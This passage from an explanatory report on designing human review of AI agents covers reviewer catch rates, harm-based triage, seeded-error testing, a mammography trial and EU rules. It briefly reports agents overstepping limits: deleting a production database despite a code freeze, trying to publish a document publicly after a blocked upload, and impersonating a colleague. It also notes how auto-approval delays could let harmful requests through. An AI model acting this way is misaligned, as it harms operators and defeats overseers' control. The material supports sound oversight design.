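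Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because people need attention and skill to use explanations, and explanations can increase misplaced trust. The web-agent study supports their point about explanations, since the new interface made people more confident in wrong answers.

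A third objection is that better-aligned AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that current safety rules still require oversight. They add that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if tired or passive reviewers prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

The argument is that reviewers get worse over hours of reviewing and lose skill over years. The Claude Code study supports the first claim, since testers caught fewer commands later in a session. The evidence for the second is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues draw on reports from developers, research on other kinds of automation, and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures how a reviewer's catch rate changes over months of overseeing agents.

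Dissanayake and colleagues found an improvement over a much shorter period. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after the researchers had shown them their results. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results of those checks better, but they did not make additional checks more often. Feedback, practice or both could explain the improvement. People who often used agents were also no worse at finding defects than people who rarely did, though 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

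The effect of a single warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

### Conditions that separate good review from poor

People without a software background can review an agent's actions fairly well if they understand what each action will do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, all described in plain language. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

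The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each action on average. Most of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, a call that many people might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

In a second group, a language model approved eight necessary actions itself and passed the other ten, seven of them unrequested, to the participants. These participants had fewer prompts, and a much higher share involved unrequested actions, but they blocked only 53.9% of those actions. Reducing the number of prompts therefore does not guarantee better judgment, at least in a session this short.

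A third group first set a standing rule for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan's study does not establish why, and some of the third group joined later, without random assignment. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is evidently a poor guide to what a reviewer lets through.

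The catch rates below come from different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

| Reviewers | How common the errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Programmers, first round | One silent defect in three tasks | 28% |
| Programmers, second round | One silent defect in three tasks | 51% |
| Users of a web agent | Half of the answers | 54% |
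| People supervising an assistant | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

The order fits the idea that people miss rare errors, but the studies also differ in how easy the errors were to recognise. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they suggest that ease of recognition matters a great deal. Silent defects were equally common in every set of Python tasks, but participants fixed 75% of them in the billing task and only 8% in another.

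Review time explains less about how well people catch errors than it might seem to. Yan's participants caught more errors in eight seconds than users of the web agent caught in nearly four minutes. A plain description of a purchase gives reviewers most of what they need to judge it, but to judge an answer from a web search, they may have to find out what the agent overlooked.

Knowing in advance what counts as an error also helps reviewers. When Saunders and colleagues blocked dangerous moves in Pong, they had defined the catastrophe themselves and could see the paddle approaching it. Developers who review an agent's code rarely have such a clear definition, so they have to work out what could be wrong and find a test that would reveal it. Most of the missed defects in the Python study were missed at that stage.

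Higher stakes plausibly improve review, but this effect is less well tested. Developers say that they check important work more carefully, and one participant in the Python study admitted to trying less hard because the tasks seemed unimportant. But the confidence ratings in that study show that people can believe they have checked enough when they have not. Someone who takes a decision seriously may spend longer on it and still test the wrong thing.

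## Choosing which actions people review and testing the review

A reviewer's time is best spent on actions that could do serious harm, that nobody can easily reverse, and that no simpler safeguard covers. A designer can find them in four steps:

1. Sort the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it.
2. Use undo, limits and outright bans wherever they can replace a person's judgment.
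3. Send people the actions that remain.
4. Add a random sample of everything else, so that reviewers also find errors nobody expected.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses five properties to decide how much freedom an AI system should have in software security: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence what the system sees. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because an error that someone can undo is only a setback.

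Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite an instruction to observe a code freeze. The company recovered the data from a snapshot, then separated development data from production data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The table shows how a designer might sort some typical actions. All but the last are based on Ghanem's examples.

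| Action | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank security alerts | Low | Yes, at once | Runs alone, people check a sample |
| Block a network address for an hour | Moderate | Yes, the block expires | Runs within fixed limits, people check a sample |
| Change the code that handles logins | High | Not after an attacker has used the flaw | A person approves each change |
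| Test an attack on a live system | High | Often not | A person authorises each target |
| Send company secrets to an outside address | High | No | Banned |

### Replacing judgment with undo, limits and bans

Undo works only if it reverses everything the agent changed. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name. With some current tools, a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Designers should therefore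 test undo on the outside systems the agent changes as well as on the agent.

Limits on an agent's actions cap the damage it can do, even if no one notices its mistakes. If an agent can refund at most $50 at a time and 20 times a day, it cannot lose more than $1,000 a day through refunds.

Bans suit actions that the agent never needs to take. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally, so a tired person cannot approve it by reflex.

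A ban should cover a result rather than one way of reaching it, because an agent may find another. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to upload a document to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, where the check blocked the attempt. The check also depends on whether a destination is public or private, because a command that is routine with a private destination can cause a leak with a public one.

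### Reviewing the riskiest actions and a sample of the rest

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them bad, and the riskiest 20% of actions contain 80% of the errors. If people review all of those and catch 90% of the bad ones (d = 0.9), they stop

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of all bad actions. Reviewing a random 20% would stop only 18%. Reviewing everything would stop 90% if reviewers stayed equally alert, but it would take five times as much work, and their catch rate would probably fall.

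The company also reviews a random 5% of the other actions.

| | Proposed | Bad | Reviewed | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20% | 200 | 40 | 200 | 36 |
| The rest | 800 | 10 | 40 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 240 | 36.45 |

The sample stops a bad action only about every other day, but it shows whether the risk ranking still works. Over 20 days, reviewers find about 9 errors in the sample. Dividing 9 by the 5% sampling rate and the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 200 errors among all the unflagged actions. Reviewers also find 720 errors among the flagged actions, and dividing by the same catch rate gives an estimate of 800. The ranking therefore still captures about 80% of the estimated 1,000 errors.

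Now suppose the agent starts making a new kind of mistake, and the riskiest 20% of actions contain only half of the 50 daily errors. Over 20 days, reviewers would find 450 errors among the flagged actions instead of 720. Without the sample, the company might think that the agent had improved. In the sample of unflagged actions, reviewers would find about 22 errors instead of 9, which suggests that more errors are going unflagged.

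### Approving actions, plans or batches

A designer also has to decide what the reviewer sees and when.

| Form of review | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether one step may run | Many prompts, little context |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the goal and approach are right | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Batch review | Whether a group of finished changes may take effect | Someone has to hold the changes back until then |
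| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Whether to stop the agent while it works | The person may notice too late |

Having people approve each action suits rare steps with serious consequences, such as deleting a customer's data, but hundreds of prompts a day wear people out. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, people would catch more errors by checking a sample of actions that run within tight limits than by approving every action. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

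When a person reviews an agent's plan, they can correct a misunderstanding before any work starts, and one decision may replace twenty approval prompts. But the agent may not follow the plan, so software should compare its actions with what was approved and ask the person again when they differ, for example when an agent that proposed to edit three files opens a fourth.

Batch review shows related steps side by side, which makes it easier to notice when permitted actions combine to cause harm. It works for code changes, draft emails and payments that the system can hold until a set time.

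Monitoring depends on how quickly a person can react compared with how quickly the agent acts. If an agent acts every two seconds and a person takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the agent takes about five more actions before it stops. That may be acceptable for edits to a draft but not for bank transfers. The stop control also has to work outside the agent's program so that the agent cannot disable it. It has to leave things in a safe state, because halting an agent halfway through moving a database can do more damage than letting it finish.

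One product can use several of these forms. OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent, Operator, to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks.

### Why two checks can add less than expected

An automatic check can screen every action first, allowing the clearly safe ones, blocking the clearly dangerous ones and sending the uncertain ones to a person. It does not get tired, but it also changes the mix of actions people see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are bad, and the check blocks 89% of those and none of the good ones. Someone who reviews everything it allowed will then find only about one bad action in every 170. It is better to send that person the uncertain cases and a small random sample.

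Designers often overestimate how much a second check adds. Suppose one check misses 20% of bad actions and another misses 10%. If their misses were unrelated, 2% of bad actions would get past both. But some bad actions are hard for both checks to recognise, so the actual share is probably higher.

| | Share of bad actions | First check misses | Second check misses | Share of all bad actions that both miss |
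|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | 80% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Hard to recognise | 20% | 80% | 40% | 6.4% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 6.5% |

More than three times as many bad actions get through as the separate miss rates suggest. In general, the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two overall miss rates. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two checks tend to miss the same cases, and here it is 4.5 percentage points. Ghanem takes this formula from a 1985 model of software failures and applies it to a program that writes code and another that checks it. The same mathematics holds for two checks in a row.

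The second check in the table catches 90% of all bad actions but only 67.5% of those the first check misses. A designer should measure the catch rate on these missed actions, because they are the only ones where the second check adds protection. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands the automatic check had missed, well below their overall rate.

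Using another company's model does not guarantee independent errors, because developers train on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a useful reduction but far smaller than independent errors would allow. Ordinary software tests do not tend to make the same errors as a language model, but they find only the faults that someone wrote them to find. Human review also provides a different kind of check, as long as the reviewer does not simply adopt the AI's reasoning.

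### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial in Swedish breast cancer screening tested one way to divide work between people and an AI system. Two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women, whose scans were randomly assigned to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

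Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how this worked in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that each score covered about a tenth of scans. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They had instructions to call back women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Scans that the AI system failed to process went to standard reading, so a technical fault led to more human review.

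| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings in the interim results, about 40,000 women per group | 46,345 | 83,231 |

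In the interim results, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found more cancers without more false alarms. The evidence that they found the cancers that matter most is weaker. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, although screening also detected a larger share of invasive cancers. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

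The risk score was also better at flagging cancers that radiologists detect than those they don't. In earlier studies of the same AI system, the tenth of scans with the highest risk scores contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but only 45% of those diagnosed between screenings. Some of these were probably not visible on the scan, but others may have been hard for both the radiologists and the AI system to detect.

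The trial changed the number of readers and gave them AI marks at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. At least one radiologist read each scan, so the results don't show that it is safe to leave most of an agent's actions unreviewed.

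*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This takes more work than the Swedish trial's method, but the AI cannot influence the first two readings.

### Staffing the queue

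Before launch, a designer should check that enough people will be available:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review / 60

An agent that takes 300 actions an hour, 24% of which need a two-minute review, creates 72 reviews an hour, which is enough work for 2.4 reviewers. With three reviewers, each spends 80% of the time reviewing, which leaves some room for busy periods. The table shows what happens when some reviewers are away.

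| Reviewers present | Reviews possible per hour | Growth of the queue per hour | Longest average review that keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | None | 2 min 30 s |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 1 min 40 s |
| 1 | 30 | 42 | 50 s |
| 0 | 0 | 72 | Not possible |

If two of the three reviewers go to lunch for an hour, they return to 42 extra cases. The full team can clear only 18 more cases an hour than arrive, so catching up takes over two hours. The reviewers will feel pressure to rush, and the one who stays behind could hide the problem by spending only 50 seconds on each case, so that no backlog forms. It is safer to slow the agent down, for example by limiting it to ten open requests at a time and giving it other work while it waits.

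Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. With one reviewer present, about 42 of every 72 requests would eventually run without review. Even if that reviewer caught 90% of the bad actions they saw, the share of all bad actions the team caught would fall to 37.5%, although nobody had decided to review less. An attacker who could make the agent send many harmless requests could also use the delay to get a harmful one approved without review.

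An unanswered request should expire or go to a backup reviewer. When waiting is dangerous, the designer can authorise a reversible response in advance, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. In Ghanem's framework, the system must not take an action that can neither wait for approval nor stay within limits set in advance. Approvals should expire too, because permission to delete old files may be sensible while a backup exists but disastrous a day later if the backup is gone.

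### Testing with seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to place known bad actions among real ones. The system must prevent these *seeded errors* from running, even if the reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 90%, give or take about 8 percentage points. A team that does 72 reviews an hour, with one seeded error in every 50 reviews, needs about 35 hours to review 50 seeded errors. The team can also measure the false-block rate by mixing in good actions that look suspicious.

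Seeded errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the seeded errors, but a later, more careful check shows they missed 30% of the agent's own errors. Ghanem calls the second figure divided by the first, here 3, the *coincident-failure ratio*. A ratio well above 1 means the reviewers share the agent's blind spots or the seeded errors are too easy. Past incidents and near misses are a good source of realistic seeded errors. The set also has to change regularly, because reviewers learn to recognise old examples, and it should stay secret from the agent.

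Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. If 1% of real actions are bad, adding one seeded error for every 100 actions doubles the number of errors reviewers see, which may keep them alert. Any extra alertness is useful, but the catch rate may fall after the seeding stops.

### Recording a judgment before the AI's answer

According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. A designer can reduce this effect by asking reviewers to record their own judgment first. For example, if an agent handles refunds, the reviewer would read the customer's complaint and choose an amount before seeing the agent's proposal.

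Comparing the two judgments also shows how the AI's answer affects the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is initially right on 160 of 200 cases. After seeing the AI's answers, they correct 20 mistakes but also change 8 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, and the 8 cases show where the AI misleads them. Recording two judgments takes time, so a company might do it only for important decisions and a random sample of others.

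### Comparing review with no review

A company can test whether review improves results overall by randomly assigning some tasks to review and others to none, then comparing harm, delay and completed work. A catch rate does not show this, because reviewers also block good actions and cause delays. The company should assign whole tasks rather than single actions, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next.

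Rare errors require large groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks that end badly with and without review. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 tasks per group. If the work could do permanent harm, the company should run the group without review in a simulated environment, or compare two forms of review instead.

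The comparison should also include the AI working alone wherever that is safe. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Comparing only the two groups of doctors would have suggested that the model was of little use for diagnosis.

### Signs that review has stopped working

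A high approval rate is a warning only if the actions contain many errors. Reviewers cannot catch more bad actions than they reject, so

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / error rate

In the worked example, 20% of the flagged actions are bad. If reviewers approve 97% of them, their catch rate is at most 15%.

Other warning signs include:

- Review times get shorter, especially while the queue is growing.
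- Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors late in a shift than early in it.
- Reviewers' first judgments often differ from the AI's, but their final decisions almost never do.
- Rejections become rarer among flagged actions while errors become more common in the random sample.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and slowing them down at important moments. Ghanem also recommends regular practice without AI. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of doctors who came to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. They found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they later did without it. The study's design cannot prove that AI caused the decline, but the decline is a reason to test reviewers' unaided skills from time to time.

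### When a company can review less

A long record of approvals does not justify less review, because careless reviewers produce the same record. Stronger evidence would be a random sample of one type of action, checked by people who catch a known share of errors, showing that errors are too rare for review to be worth the effort. Before reducing review of actions that do more harm, the company should also show that it can undo them or that an independent check catches most of the errors.

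The company can then reduce review in stages, such as from every action of that type to half and then to a tenth, while continuing the random sample. Someone should be responsible for each reduction. A new model, tool or kind of task can change which mistakes the agent makes. The earlier evidence may then no longer apply, so the company should return to fuller review until it has tested the agent again.

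### What the law and international guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law classes many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people overseeing a system should be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires that they be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. When a system identifies a person from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

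These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Most of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance are still in development.

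Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give its reviewers training, authority and a stop button and still find that they miss most errors, so it needs tests, such as planting known errors among the actions they review, to know whether the oversight is effective.

Voluntary guidance deals more directly with agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up recommendations after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They accept that people cannot approve every action an agent takes during a long task. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also recommend combining individual approval, live monitoring, batch review and help from AI. Under their recommendations, agents should gain more freedom only after performing reliably, and people should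 be able to pause, redirect or stop them at any time. Whoever controls an agent's environment should also be able to reverse the agent's effects on it. Singapore's own framework for AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set.
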